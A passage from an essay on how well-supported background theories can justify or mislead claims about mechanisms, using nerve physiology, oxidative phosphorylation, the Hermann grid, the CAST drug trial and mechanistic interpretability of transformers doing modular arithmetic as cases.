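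Most mechanisms have several steps, which makes a detailed account harder to support than a vague one. If each of four linked steps has a probability of 0.9 given the ones before it, the whole chain has a probability of 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. With ten steps, it would be about 0.35. The same arithmetic applies to a claim that a language model reaches its answer in four stages, so someone who finds each stage convincing may easily overestimate the probability of the whole claim.

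Scientists rarely have numbers like these, and Hodgkin and Huxley assigned none. The formula is still useful because it separates questions that "theory supports this mechanism" combines.

### Support that does not reach every consequence

Evidence can support a theory without supporting a mechanism that the theory implies, as an example with a pack of cards shows.

Someone draws a card from a shuffled pack of 52. The probability that it is the ace of spades is 1/52. If they learn that the card is black, that probability doubles to 1/26, but only because the news rules out the red suits. Although the ace of spades is an ace, the probability that the card is an ace stays at 1/13, since it was 4/52 before and is 2/26 now.

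A consequence can even become less probable. If the card is the ace of spades, it is also either an ace or red. Before we learn that the card is black, the probability that it is either an ace or red is 28/52, or about 0.54. Afterwards, only the two black aces fit that description, so the probability is 2/26, or about 0.08.

Scientific theories also combine several claims, and an experiment may test only some of them. When Hodgkin and Huxley's equations reproduced the shape of the nerve signal, this supported the combined claim that the equations are accurate and that four charged particles control each potassium pathway. But it may have done so only by supporting the accuracy of the equations, which is why Hodgkin and Huxley refused to count it as evidence for the particles.

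A consequence can never be less probable than the theory that entails it. If a theory has a probability of 0.95 given all the evidence, everything it entails has a probability of at least 0.95. Scientists can go wrong by assigning this probability to the whole theory based on experiments that tested only part of it, and then applying the untested part to a new case.

### Inference to the best explanation

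Many philosophers would leave out this arithmetic and say that the semi-conservative mechanism was the best explanation of the bands, which was a reason to believe it. Gilbert Harman named this reasoning "inference to the best explanation" in 1965. As Norton (2021) recounts in *The Material Theory of Induction*, Harman held that one may infer a hypothesis if it would explain the evidence better than any other hypothesis. He suggested that a better explanation might be simpler or more plausible, but did not develop the idea.

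Peter Lipton tried to fill this gap in a 2004 book. He distinguished the likeliest explanation, which is most probably true, from the loveliest, which would provide the most understanding if it were true. A rule to infer the likeliest explanation wouldn't help scientists, because they are trying to find out which explanation is likeliest. Lipton proposed that loveliness is a guide to likeliness. *Lipton and Inference to the Best Explanation* (Aizawa, 2025) lists the qualities that Lipton thought make an explanation lovely: it specifies a mechanism, is precise, has wide scope, is simple, leads to further research and fits background beliefs.

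Fit with background beliefs can clearly make a hypothesis more probable, and it is close to what borrowed support means. It is less obvious why the other qualities should. Woodward (2024) compares explanation to prediction in *The Place of Explanation in Scientific Inquiry*. It would be very useful to predict diabetes or schizophrenia from a handful of genes, but that is no reason to think anyone can, and in fact these diseases depend on very large numbers of genes, each with a small effect. Similarly, if a hypothesis would explain a great deal if it were true, that is a good reason to investigate it but not a reason to believe it.

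Woodward thinks that scientists usually reason by "inference to the only explanation". They list the possible explanations and look for further evidence that all but one are false. The Meselson–Stahl experiment partly fits this description. The dispersive mechanism implied that the intermediate band would keep shifting over the generations, but the band did not shift. The conservative mechanism fits less well, because until Rolfe's experiment biologists had no direct evidence against joined molecules, only no reason to expect them.

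Both accounts depend on the list of explanations that scientists start with. Bas van Fraassen objected in 1989 that the best explanation on the list may only be the best of a bad lot. Davey (2023) presents this objection as a dilemma in *On Inferring Explanations and Inference to the Best Explanation*. If "best" means better than every possible explanation, scientists would have to compare their hypothesis with ones nobody has thought of. If it only means better than the others on the list, being best gives them little reason to believe the hypothesis, since all of them may be poor.

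One way to answer van Fraassen is to show that a list of candidate mechanisms is complete. The philosopher Sherrilyn Roush suggested that this was possible for DNA, because a copy must contain all, some or none of an original strand. Weber replies that the three mechanisms do not cover every case, since a cell might destroy the original and build two new molecules. He makes the more modest claim that the double helix and the need to preserve the sequence of bases ruled out so many alternatives that no other known mechanism could meet these requirements and also explain the bands.

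Weber's answer to van Fraassen is persuasive for DNA because the chemistry behind the requirements was well established, but it does not show that scientists can always answer him. When they know little about what a mechanism must be like, they have no good way to tell whether their list of candidates includes the right one. They can still reserve some probability for mechanisms nobody has proposed, as in the calculation with the overlooked rival, but they need background knowledge to decide how much.

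### Whether the explanation or the facts do the work

Norton goes further and argues that facts about the particular subject justify these inferences, that explanation adds no support of its own, and that no general rule about good explanations is needed. He divides the reasoning into two steps. Scientists first show that one hypothesis does better than its rivals, either because the evidence contradicts the rivals or because the rivals need extra assumptions that no evidence supports, a burden he calls "evidential debt". They then move from "better than these rivals" to "best of all", a step Norton thinks is often weak and often left unstated.

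Mercury's orbit slowly rotates, and Newton's theory could not account for about 45 arcseconds of this rotation per century. Einstein showed in 1915 that general relativity implies the missing amount without any special assumption. Hugo von Seeliger had offered a more ordinary explanation, that thinly spread matter near the sun was pulling on the planet. Norton (2016), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, argues that if astronomers had found enough of this matter, the elegance of Einstein's theory could not have saved it. Seeliger's explanation failed because astronomers lacked evidence for the matter.

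Norton also complains that philosophers choose misleading examples, such as footprints or snowshoe tracks in the snow. Nobody seriously doubts what made the tracks, so the example hides the hardest part of scientific reasoning, which is ruling out credible rivals. He has a similar objection to Lipton's main scientific example. In the 1840s Ignaz Semmelweis noticed that far more women died of childbed fever in one division of a Vienna maternity hospital than in the other. Doctors in that division were delivering babies after performing autopsies. When Semmelweis made them disinfect their hands, the extra deaths stopped. Norton points out that one circumstance changed and the effect disappeared, so nobody needs to judge which explanation is loveliest.

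Norton's view fits the DNA experiment well. The conservative mechanism had an evidential debt because it needed the assumption that molecules were joined, and Rolfe's result made that assumption much harder to support. But the view gives little guidance on how large a debt is too large. Norton notes that Darwin's theory of evolution had serious debts in the nineteenth century. It needed the earth to be extremely old, and it needed intermediate forms that nobody had found. Darwin and his supporters thought the rest of the evidence outweighed these problems, but Norton offers no general method for deciding when such a judgment is justified. The probability formula does represent such a debt, as a low probability for the extra assumption, but it does not determine how low that probability should be.

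Roche and Sober (2013), in *Explanatoriness is evidentially irrelevant*, reach a similar conclusion through probability theory. Let H be a hypothesis, O an observation, and E the claim that H would explain O if both were true. They argue that

P(H | O and E) = P(H | O)

so that once scientists have taken account of O, learning E should not change their confidence in H. Their main example is smoking. Lange (2023), in *A false dichotomy in denying explanatoriness any role in confirmation*, gives a version in which 30 per cent of a large sample of people over 50 smoked heavily before that age, but 70 per cent of those with lung cancer did. If all we know about Joe is that he is over 50, the probability that he smoked heavily is about 0.3. If we learn that he has lung cancer, it becomes about 0.7. If we then learn that smoking would explain his cancer, it stays at 0.7, because the figure for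 people with lung cancer already tells us how many of them smoked.

The statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that smoking does not cause lung cancer, and that a single gene both makes people want to smoke and makes them prone to the disease. If he had been right, smoking would not have explained Joe's cancer, but the estimated probability that Joe smoked would still have been 0.7. Roche and Sober accept that it matters whether Fisher was right, because persuading people to stop smoking should reduce the number of cancer cases if smoking causes cancer, but not if the gene does.

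Lange accepts that learning E changes nothing in this example but denies that explanation is irrelevant to it. The 70 per cent figure applies to Joe only if the causes of his smoking or not smoking are much like those in the sample. If Joe were an extraterrestrial, it would not apply to him. So the calculation already depends on a belief about what could explain Joe's behaviour. This is a fair reply, but both sides still agree that explanatory considerations affect probabilities through background beliefs. They disagree about whether some of those beliefs have to be about explanation.

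The useful lesson from Roche and Sober is not to count borrowed support twice. Anyone who has already counted Nernst's equation in favour of the sodium hypothesis, and then adds more support because the hypothesis "explains the current so well", is probably counting the equation again. Judgments about explanation can still be useful where no frequencies are available, as in this case, where nobody had statistics on how often axons use sodium. To estimate how likely a result is under a certain mechanism, a scientist may have to work out step by step how the mechanism would produce it, and Weber points out that this is the same work as constructing an explanation.

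Aizawa (2026), in *A Material Theory of Abduction*, accepts many of Norton's criticisms but thinks abduction survives them. The accounts Norton criticizes are meant to identify the best of several explanations, so they need a list of explanatory virtues that nobody can define precisely. Aizawa claims only that when a hypothesis explains a result, that is some reason to believe it. Hodgkin and Huxley's first experiment, for example, gave the sodium hypothesis some support, but it took many experiments to build a strong case. Aizawa's theory also depends on local facts, as Norton requires, such as the tendency of sodium ions to move to where they are less concentrated.

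This is a more realistic picture of how scientists write. Lipton himself conceded, in reply to a critic, that a single paper may argue for one hypothesis without discussing its rivals. But Aizawa's reason for thinking that explanation provides support is less convincing. He argues that a sodium influx could not explain the current if there were no influx, so the explanation presupposes the influx. That is true of a correct explanation, but before the experiments Hodgkin and Huxley knew only that an influx would explain the current if it occurred. The same was true of other hypotheses, such as the hypothesis that sodium helps another ion to enter. Aizawa's own description of the experiment suggests that rivals mattered. He notes that returning the axon to sea water made it unlikely that the sodium-free solution had simply damaged it.

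### Four conditions for sound borrowed support

These positions differ on what explanation contributes, but the cases suggest four conditions a background theory should meet before scientists rely on it to support a mechanism. A theory can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

1. The theory has independent evidence. Chemists had tested Nernst's equation on salt solutions, and physicists had studied centrifuges before anyone used them to find out how cells copy DNA. If scientists instead adjust a theory until it fits the case at hand, its agreement with that case is not a reason to give it a high probability.

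2. The theory applies to this system. In the invented example, doubt on this point alone was enough to reduce the mechanism's probability from 0.70 to 0.38. Meselson and Stahl dealt with it by testing their method on viral DNA in the same kind of solution. Hodgkin and Huxley were in a strong position because Nernst's equation holds however the ions get across the membrane.

3. The theory bears on this specific hypothesis. The mechanism has to be more probable if the theory is true than if it is not. Boltzmann's principle supported the idea that a charged component of the nerve membrane moves, but it did not favour any particular structure for that component.

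4. Scientists have considered the serious rivals. They need to know what the rivals predict before they can say how strongly a result favours the mechanism. This does not mean that they must examine every conceivable alternative. Davey describes coming home to an uprooted houseplant, pawprints around it and a guilty-looking dog with soil on its nose. He thinks it is reasonable to blame the dog without comparing other explanations. If he then heard that a local burglar uproots houseplants and frames dogs, he would have to look for more evidence. What counts as a serious rival depends on background knowledge, so scientists who know little about a system may fail to recognise one.

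## When support from a theory has misled

A theory can be well supported and still lead scientists to the wrong mechanism. For about twenty years, biochemists searched without success for a compound that a well-understood reaction had led them to expect. Neurophysiologists explained an optical illusion by the known behaviour of cells in the eye, until someone bent the figure's lines and the illusion disappeared. Cardiologists gave heart patients drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats, but the drugs increased deaths.

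### A compound that nobody could isolate

Cells power most of their activities with a molecule called ATP, which they make by using energy to attach phosphate to a smaller molecule, ADP. Animal cells make most of their ATP through oxidative phosphorylation, which happens in compartments called mitochondria. Proteins in the inner membrane of a mitochondrion, known as the respiratory chain, pass electrons from digested food to oxygen, which releases energy. By the early 1950s biochemists knew that the chain's activity drove ATP production, but not how.

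They did understand a simpler process. When cells break down sugar, an enzyme oxidises a fragment of the sugar and captures some of the released energy in a new chemical bond. Phosphate then replaces the enzyme in that bond, and the resulting compound passes its phosphate to ADP. In 1953 the biochemist E. C. Slater proposed that the respiratory chain works in a similar way:

AH₂ + B + C → A~C + BH₂

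A~C + ADP + phosphate → A + C + ATP

A and B are neighbouring members of the chain, C is an unknown substance, and the wavy line stands for a bond that can supply a lot of energy. A~C is the unobserved intermediate. The proposal could also explain "uncouplers", chemicals that let the chain keep running but stop it from making ATP. They might break up A~C before ADP could react with it.

Several laboratories announced candidates for the intermediate, but later work confirmed none of them. Supporters could reply that the compound was unstable or scarce, which was reasonable for a while. It was harder to explain why mitochondria made ATP this way only when their membranes formed closed compartments, since a reaction between dissolved compounds should not need a compartment. It was also unclear why uncouplers with such different structures should all attack the same bond.

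In 1961 Peter Mitchell proposed that the compound did not exist. He suggested that the respiratory chain pumps protons across the membrane, and that they flow back through an enzyme that uses their energy to make ATP. The force on the protons, expressed as a voltage, is

Δp = Δψ + (2.3RT/F) ΔpH

where Δψ is the voltage across the membrane and ΔpH is the difference in acidity, both counted as positive when they drive protons back. R, T and F have the same meanings as in Nernst's equation. At room temperature, each unit of pH is worth about 59 mV. Mitchell's proposal explained why the membrane had to be closed, since protons would otherwise leak around the enzyme. It also explained the uncouplers, most of which are weak acids that can carry protons through a membrane.

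André Jagendorf and Ernest Uribe tested the idea in 1966 on chloroplasts, the compartments in which plants use light to make ATP. They soaked spinach chloroplasts in acid at pH 4 until the insides became acidic too, then moved them to a solution at pH 8 that contained ADP and phosphate. The chloroplasts made ATP in the dark. By the formula, a difference of four pH units supplies about 240 mV, so Mitchell could explain the result without light or electron flow. Supporters of the chemical intermediate could still answer that the proton gradient might have driven their reaction backwards and produced A~C.

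Efraim Racker and Walther Stoeckenius made this answer much less plausible in 1974. They built artificial vesicles, tiny closed bubbles of membrane, from soybean lipids. They fitted the membrane with a bacterial protein that pumps protons when light strikes it, and with the ATP-making enzyme from cow heart mitochondria. When they shone light on the vesicles, ATP was made. The vesicles had no respiratory chain to produce A~C, and it would have been a strange coincidence if a bacterial pump could produce it instead.

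Mitchell won the Nobel Prize in 1978, although he was wrong about some of the details. He thought protons took part directly in the reaction that forms ATP. Biochemists later found that the flow of protons turns part of the enzyme, and this rotation changes the shape of the sites where ATP forms.

Slater's hypothesis did not meet the condition that the background theory must apply to the system in question. The evidence about the breakdown of sugar was excellent, but it came from enzymes that work in solution. Nobody had shown that enzymes embedded in a membrane capture energy in the same way, and the need for a closed compartment was a reason to doubt that they did.

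### Smudges at the crossings

The Hermann grid consists of white lines that cross at right angles on a black background. Most people see grey smudges at the crossings, except at the one they are looking at. Ludimar Hermann described the illusion in 1870, and in 1960 the neurophysiologist Günter Baumgartner proposed an explanation based on retinal ganglion cells, which carry signals from the eye to the brain.

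The receptive field of such a cell is the area in which light affects its activity. Stephen Kuffler reported in 1953 that some ganglion cells fire more when light falls on the centre of the field and less when it falls on the surrounding ring. Suppose that a cell's response is 1 when light fills the centre, minus 0.8 times the proportion of the ring that is lit, and that each stretch of white line leading away from the centre lights an eighth of the ring. When the field is centred halfway between two crossings, two stretches light a quarter of the ring, so the response is 1 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.8. When it is centred on a crossing, four stretches light half the ring, and the response falls to 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. These numbers are invented, but any similar ones give a weaker response at the crossing. Baumgartner proposed that people see this weaker response as a smudge.

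*Scientific Constitutive Abduction* presents Baumgartner's argument as resting entirely on background beliefs. His very brief paper described no experiment in which he showed anyone a grid or recorded from a cell, but he trusted his explanation enough to calculate the size of receptive fields in the human eye from it.

Spillmann (1999), in *From elements to perception*, draws on his own memories of the Freiburg laboratories to describe more experiments. Subjects walked towards and away from a grid to find the distance at which the smudges were strongest. Baumgartner assumed that this happens when a line is exactly as wide as the centre of a receptive field. On that assumption, the centres were about a twelfth of a degree wide where vision is sharpest. The lines of most grids are too wide for such small fields, which explains why people see no smudge where they look directly. Later estimates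 rose to as much as 3 degrees towards the edge of vision, and this increase agreed with recordings from cats and monkeys. Baumgartner also recorded from a cell in a cat's visual cortex that responded well to a vertical or a horizontal bar but much less to both together.

The hypothesis did gain evidence of its own, and it was reasonable to hold. In the 1994 review *The Hermann Grid Illusion*, Spillmann still thought the most plausible explanation was inhibition in the retina, or in the relay station between the retina and the cortex, with some contribution from the cortex. One known difficulty was that the smudges grow stronger as more crossings line up, even though a single receptive field covers only a small part of the grid.

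The most damaging evidence came from János Geier and colleagues, who bent the figure's lines into gentle waves but kept the crossings at right angles. Their 2004 conference abstract, reprinted in Bach's *Grid Illusions, curved, Hermann Grid*, reports that the smudges vanished even when the height of the waves was less than a tenth of their length. Measurements with 29 people supported this. Geier points out in *Stopping the Hermann grid illusion by sine distortion* that the straight and wavy grids stimulate the receptive fields equally. In the invented example, the response at a crossing would be 0.6 in both grids, so both should have smudges.

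Howe and Livingstone (2007), in *The Use of the Cancellation Technique to Quantify the Hermann Grid Illusion*, repeated the observation with four people, none of whom saw smudges on a wavy grid or a knotted one. They also tested a common way of measuring the illusion, in which researchers put a white disk on a crossing and dimmed it until it disappeared, assuming that a stronger smudge would hide a brighter disk. The disk was just as hard to see on the distorted grids, which had no smudges, so studies that relied on this method had measured a different effect.

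Schiller and Carvey (2005), in *The Hermann grid illusion revisited*, call the retinal theory "untenable". They report that some changes to the grid weaken or remove the illusion while barely affecting how ganglion cells should respond, and that other changes affect those responses without removing the illusion. They add that the receptive fields are not laid out as the theory assumes. MIT's *The Neural Control of Vision* also cites the illusion's survival when black and white are swapped as evidence against the theory. This evidence is weaker, because the retina also has ganglion cells with the opposite arrangement, which could produce the effect for dark lines.

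Retinal inhibition may still contribute to the illusion. Hamburger, Baier and Spillmann (2012), in *The Tilted Hermann Grid Illusion*, found that the smudges persist under some tilt or curvature and disappear with more. But stronger inhibition at the crossings cannot be sufficient, since the wavy grid has it too. Schiller and Carvey propose that the smudges come from cells in the visual cortex that respond to lines of a particular orientation. *Dynamic decorrelation as a unifying principle* describes a computer model in which the visual system suppresses redundant activity, and the model correctly predicts smudges on the straight grid and none on a slightly wavy one.

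Baumgartner's argument didn't meet the condition that the theory must bear on the specific hypothesis. Kuffler's findings made it likely that ganglion cells respond less at a crossing. They gave much less support to the claim that this difference is what people see, because they are also compatible with the illusion arising in the cortex. The cat cell that seemed to confirm the retinal explanation was in the cortex.

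### Extra heartbeats

After a heart attack, many patients have early extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers. When hospitals started monitoring heart rhythms continuously in the late 1960s, doctors began to see these beats as possible precursors of a fatal arrhythmia, a disturbance in which the heart no longer pumps properly. According to *Diagnostic and prognostic significance of premature ventricular complexes*, they treated the extra beats in hospital patients for two decades without empirical evidence that this helped. They reasoned that drugs would suppress the extra beats, and that fewer extra beats would mean fewer deaths from arrhythmia.

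The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this from 1987. Its main drugs, encainide and flecainide, block the channels that carry the sodium current Hodgkin and Huxley had studied in the squid. According to a copy of the trial's registry entry published by Veeva, doctors first gave patients a drug openly, then randomly assigned only those who responded to receive either a drug or a placebo. The first step of the reasoning was therefore true of the patients in the trial, since the drugs did suppress their extra beats.

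The investigators stopped giving encainide and flecainide in April 1989. The final analysis covered an average of ten months of treatment:

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other deaths | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 | 26 |

NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reported that the difference in total deaths was highly significant. About 8.3 per cent of patients on the drugs died, compared with 3.5 per cent of those on placebo, so the risk of death was about 2.4 times as high on the drugs. The trial continued with a third drug, moricizine. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports that the investigators changed the rules to enrol patients more likely to have serious arrhythmias. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a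 cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 not taking it, and the investigators stopped this part early too.

Extra beats could still be harmful despite these results, because a drug can affect the risk of death in several ways at once and a trial measures only the total effect. Suppose that suppressing the extra beats saved one patient in every hundred. The drugs raised deaths by 4.8 per hundred overall, so they would have caused about 5.8 deaths per hundred in some other way. If suppressing the beats saved nobody, the drugs would have caused 4.8 deaths per hundred in other ways. The trial cannot distinguish between these cases. Extra beats may also be mainly a sign of a damaged heart, in which case suppressing them would do little to reduce the danger.

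The most likely harmful effect is that the drugs made arrhythmias more deadly. They block sodium channels, which slows the electrical signal through the heart. This can stop an extra beat, but in damaged muscle it can also let a signal circle back and excite the same tissue again. The investigators wrote in 1991 that the mechanism behind the extra deaths was unknown. Non-fatal problems were equally common in both groups, which suggests that the drugs made dangerous events more lethal rather than more frequent.

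The case for the treatment failed the condition that scientists must consider the serious rivals. One such rival was that the drug could cause new arrhythmias. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* notes that safety data from 1980 and 1985 had already linked flecainide to them, especially in patients with heart disease. Anyone who asked how the drug might kill a patient could have listed this possibility beside the hoped-for benefit, but without figures for either effect, they could not have worked out which was larger.

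A defender of physiology could reply that nobody should have expected it to settle that question alone. Dragulinescu (2018), in *Grading the Quality of Evidence of Mechanisms*, discusses the view of the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson that a causal claim in medicine needs two kinds of evidence. Evidence about mechanisms helps to show that a correlation is not accidental. Population studies show the net effect, which may be unclear from the mechanism because other processes can strengthen or cancel its effect. On this view, the doctors' mistake was to treat so many patients before anyone had run a trial. This is a good defence of studying mechanisms, but it also implies that a plausible mechanism was not enough to justify the treatment.

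Doctors can also rely too much on the trial itself. All the patients in CAST had had a heart attack within the previous two years, and *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly extended the results to other kinds of heart disease. This is the same objection as the one against Slater, that good evidence about one system may not apply to another. The objection doesn't show that flecainide is safe in those other patients, and a doctor with no direct evidence may still have good reason to be cautious.

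### Derivation and analogy

In a derivation, a scientist states premises and works out what follows from them, as Hodgkin and Huxley did when they predicted the effect of diluting the sodium. If the prediction fails, the scientist can check each premise to find the false one.

Baumgartner's argument was largely a derivation too. The structure of the receptive fields and the shape of the grid imply that certain cells respond less at the crossings. To explain the illusion, he also had to assume that these responses determine how bright the crossings look, which the theory of receptive fields did not imply. But because he had been so specific, Geier could work out what should happen on a wavy grid and show that it did not. The cardiologists' reasoning also implied something definite, that patients on the drugs should die less often, and the trial refuted it in under two years. Vaguer claims,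 such as that the illusion has something to do with contrast or that extra beats are related to health, would have survived these tests but been much less useful.

An analogy starts from similarities. The breakdown of sugar and the respiratory chain both involve oxidation and both produce ATP, so perhaps they share an intermediate of the same kind. This argument has no premise that every process with the first two features must have the third. Dragulinescu discusses criteria for evidence of mechanisms from Brendan Clarke and colleagues. Under these criteria, a known analogous mechanism supports a hypothesis, a weak analogy counts against it, and the absence of the mechanism in similar systems counts against it more strongly.

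Part of Slater's proposal did not need the analogy. Energy released by the respiratory chain ends up in ATP, so by conservation of energy, something must hold it or pass it on in between. Mitchell accepted this. The analogy added only the idea that a chemical compound holds the energy, which proved wrong. This idea was also slow to refute, because the analogy did not imply how stable or abundant the compound should be. A failed search could therefore always mean that the chemists had not looked carefully enough.

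Scientists can strengthen an analogy by finding out which similarities matter and testing for them in the new system. Jagendorf and Uribe's result came from chloroplasts, so applying it to mitochondria also relied on an analogy. Racker and Stoeckenius provided the evidence this analogy needed by showing that the mitochondrial enzyme can also make ATP from a flow of protons. They took the enzyme from cow hearts and used a bacterial pump to supply the protons.

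## What network design and the mathematics of a task can support

Slater went wrong because he applied a theory of enzymes in solution to enzymes in a membrane. Interpretability researchers run less risk of this mistake when they reason from a network's design or from the mathematics of its task. They know exactly what arithmetic a network performs because people designed it, and for some small artificial tasks they have a complete mathematical theory of what any solution must achieve. This knowledge is the closest thing the field has to Nernst's equation.

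### What an attention head can copy

In 2021 Nelson Elhage and colleagues split the operation of an attention head into two parts. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, write it as follows, where x(s) is the residual vector at position s and c(d) is what the head adds at position d:

c(d) = Σ A(d,s) W_O W_V x(s)

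The sum runs over all positions s up to and including d. The attention weights A(d,s) set how much the head takes from each position. To find them, the network first computes a score for every pair of positions,

score(d,s) = x(d)ᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x(s) / √(head dimension)

and then converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one. So the query-key product W_QᵀW_K determines where the head takes information from. The output-value product W_O W_V determines what it takes and in what form it passes it on.

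Researchers study the products because the separate matrices are partly arbitrary. Doubling every number in W_V and halving every number in W_O would not change the head's behavior.

We can use these products to prove a claim false. If the residual vector has 128 numbers and each head works with only 32, as in a network described below, the output-value product has a rank of at most 32, so the head ignores at least 96 of the 128 dimensions of whatever it copies from. A claim that the head copies a feature represented by direction v is wrong if W_O W_V v is zero, whatever the other evidence. The same check works across layers. In the A B C A B circuit, the second head finds the right position by using what the first head wrote there. That would be impossible if the second head's query-key matrix ignored everything that the first head's output-value matrix can write.

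The products provide much less evidence about roles, because the directions have no labels. Suppose a head copies direction v from the position of "Dallas", and this raises the probability of "Austin". Direction v might represent "Texas", or it might be something that training attached to several words that often appear near "Austin". The matrices could be the same in both cases. They also describe what the head would do with every possible input, including those that never occur. Knowledge of the design certainly applies to the network, but it provides almost no support for most claims about roles.

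### Algorithms that need too many steps

A transformer handles all the tokens of a prompt in parallel and passes them through a fixed number of layers. If an algorithm needs a hundred steps, each of which depends on the last, a four-layer network cannot carry it out in that form. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal made this idea precise in 2023. They proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve using gates that count their inputs. Following a long series of shuffles of five cards and reporting the final order is probably not in this class. (Nobody has proved this, but most complexity theorists believe it.)

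The limit concerns series of any length, so a particular network may still get every series of ten shuffles right. A language model can also avoid the limit by writing down the order after each shuffle, because it goes through its layers again for every token it writes. Where the limit does apply, it excludes only algorithms that are too sequential. Both hypotheses about the Dallas prompt need only a few steps, so it excludes neither. It also doesn't exclude memorization in a network that adds pairs of small numbers, which could store all the answers.

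### Addition on a circle

In modular addition, numbers start again from zero at a fixed point, as on a twelve-hour clock, where 9 + 5 gives 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. For each pair of numbers from 0 to 112, it had to give every possible answer a score, called a logit. The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 pairs. It soon answered all the training pairs correctly but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to answer nearly all the others correctly too. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

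A stored table of the training answers could not explain the later success, so the network must have found a general method. According to Nanda and colleagues, it treats numbers as angles. It represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on a circle, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. To add a and b, it has to add their angles, but it has only the coordinates. Two trigonometric identities solve this problem:

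cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The attention heads and the MLP compute these two quantities. The last part of the network then uses a third identity to score each candidate answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

This reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right answer. For example, if a is 100 and b is 50, their sum is 150, which is 37 modulo 113. If c is 37, then a + b − c is 113, a whole number of turns around the circle.

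With a frequency of 1, though, the wrong answer 38 would score about 0.998, almost as high as the correct answer, 37, so the network needs more than one frequency. It mainly uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds their scores. If all five counted equally, 37 would score 5 and 38 would score about −2.

### The evidence for the circle

Nanda and colleagues first found that the network's activations rise and fall regularly as the inputs change. This suggested that the network uses the identities, but didn't show that it combines the waves in the way they require. To test this, they examined the matrix that leads from the 512 MLP neurons to the logits and found that ten directions account for almost all of it, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. If the network uses the identities, the activations along these directions should be multiples of cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a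 + b)). Those functions explained between 93 and 98 per cent of the variance. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula using a single frequency explained over 85 per cent of the variance in the neuron's activation.

They then altered the network and measured its loss, a number that is lower when the predictions are better:

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
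| Keep only the ten directions | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Remove the ten directions | 5.27 |

Guessing at random among 113 answers would give a loss of about 4.7, so the network does worse than chance without the ten directions. Removing everything else instead slightly improves its performance. This evidence is more thorough than the evidence for most claims about circuits.

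The account also helped explain how the network learned. Nanda and colleagues measured how much the network's performance on the training data depended on the five frequencies. This dependence grew between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while performance on new sums was still poor, so the general method was forming well before anyone could have detected it from the answers. Performance on new sums improved suddenly later, as the network lost its memorised solution.

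Fourier theory, the mathematics of breaking functions down into waves, played a different part here from Nernst's equation in the squid experiments. It guarantees that any list of 113 numbers is a sum of waves, so finding waves in the network is not evidence in itself, but finding that the network needs only five of the 56 possible frequencies is. The theory also guarantees that the proposed algorithm gives the right answers. That doesn't make a trained network likely to use the algorithm, since a table of answers would also be correct. One of Nanda's colleagues noticed the regular patterns early in the project, and the team then used the theory to work out exactly what else to look for. Most of the support for the algorithm came from those tests, and little came from the theory itself.

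Researchers' conclusions also depend on which version of the theory they use. Networks can also learn to multiply modulo a prime number, and earlier analyses found that they use all the frequencies, which suggested a less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this result to the wrong choice of waves. Every nonzero number modulo a prime is a power of one suitable number, so multiplying the numbers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. When the researchers used waves that run along the exponents, only a few frequencies remained and the neurons fell into clear groups. The network was again adding on a circle. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in a model that does modular addition with images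 of the numbers.

### Clocks, pizzas and shuffled cards

Later in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that networks can learn modular addition in another way. They named Nanda's algorithm the "clock" and the new one the "pizza". Both place the numbers on circles, but the pizza algorithm starts by adding the coordinates of a and b directly:

cos(wa) + cos(wb) = 2 cos(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b)/2)

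sin(wa) + sin(wb) = 2 cos(w(a − b)/2) sin(w(a + b)/2)

All pairs with the same sum modulo 113 give points on a single line through the centre of the circle. The MLP can therefore find the answer by working out which line the point is on, without multiplying cos(wa) by cos(wb). This method's weakness is the factor cos(w(a − b)/2), which is close to zero when a and b lie on opposite sides of the circle. The point is then near the centre, where the lines are hard to tell apart, so the logits should be weaker for such pairs. In the clock algorithm, the logits should not depend on a − b.

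Both algorithms produce circles and a few frequencies, so finding only these could not have shown which one a network was using. Zhong and colleagues could tell the algorithms apart because they had worked out a measurement that should differ between them. Which one a network learned depended partly on how it used attention. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that small changes in design and training settings can lead to different circuits, but proposes that the solutions share a single algorithm at a more abstract level. That may be right, but it would not settle how a given network computes the sum from its inputs.

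A similar dispute arose over groups. In mathematics, a group is a set of elements together with a way to combine them and undo them. One example is the set of 120 ways to rearrange five cards. Chughtai and colleagues (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, generalised Nanda's account to such tasks, using a theory that represents each element a by a matrix ρ(a). Multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix for the combined element:

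ρ(a) ρ(b) = ρ(ab)

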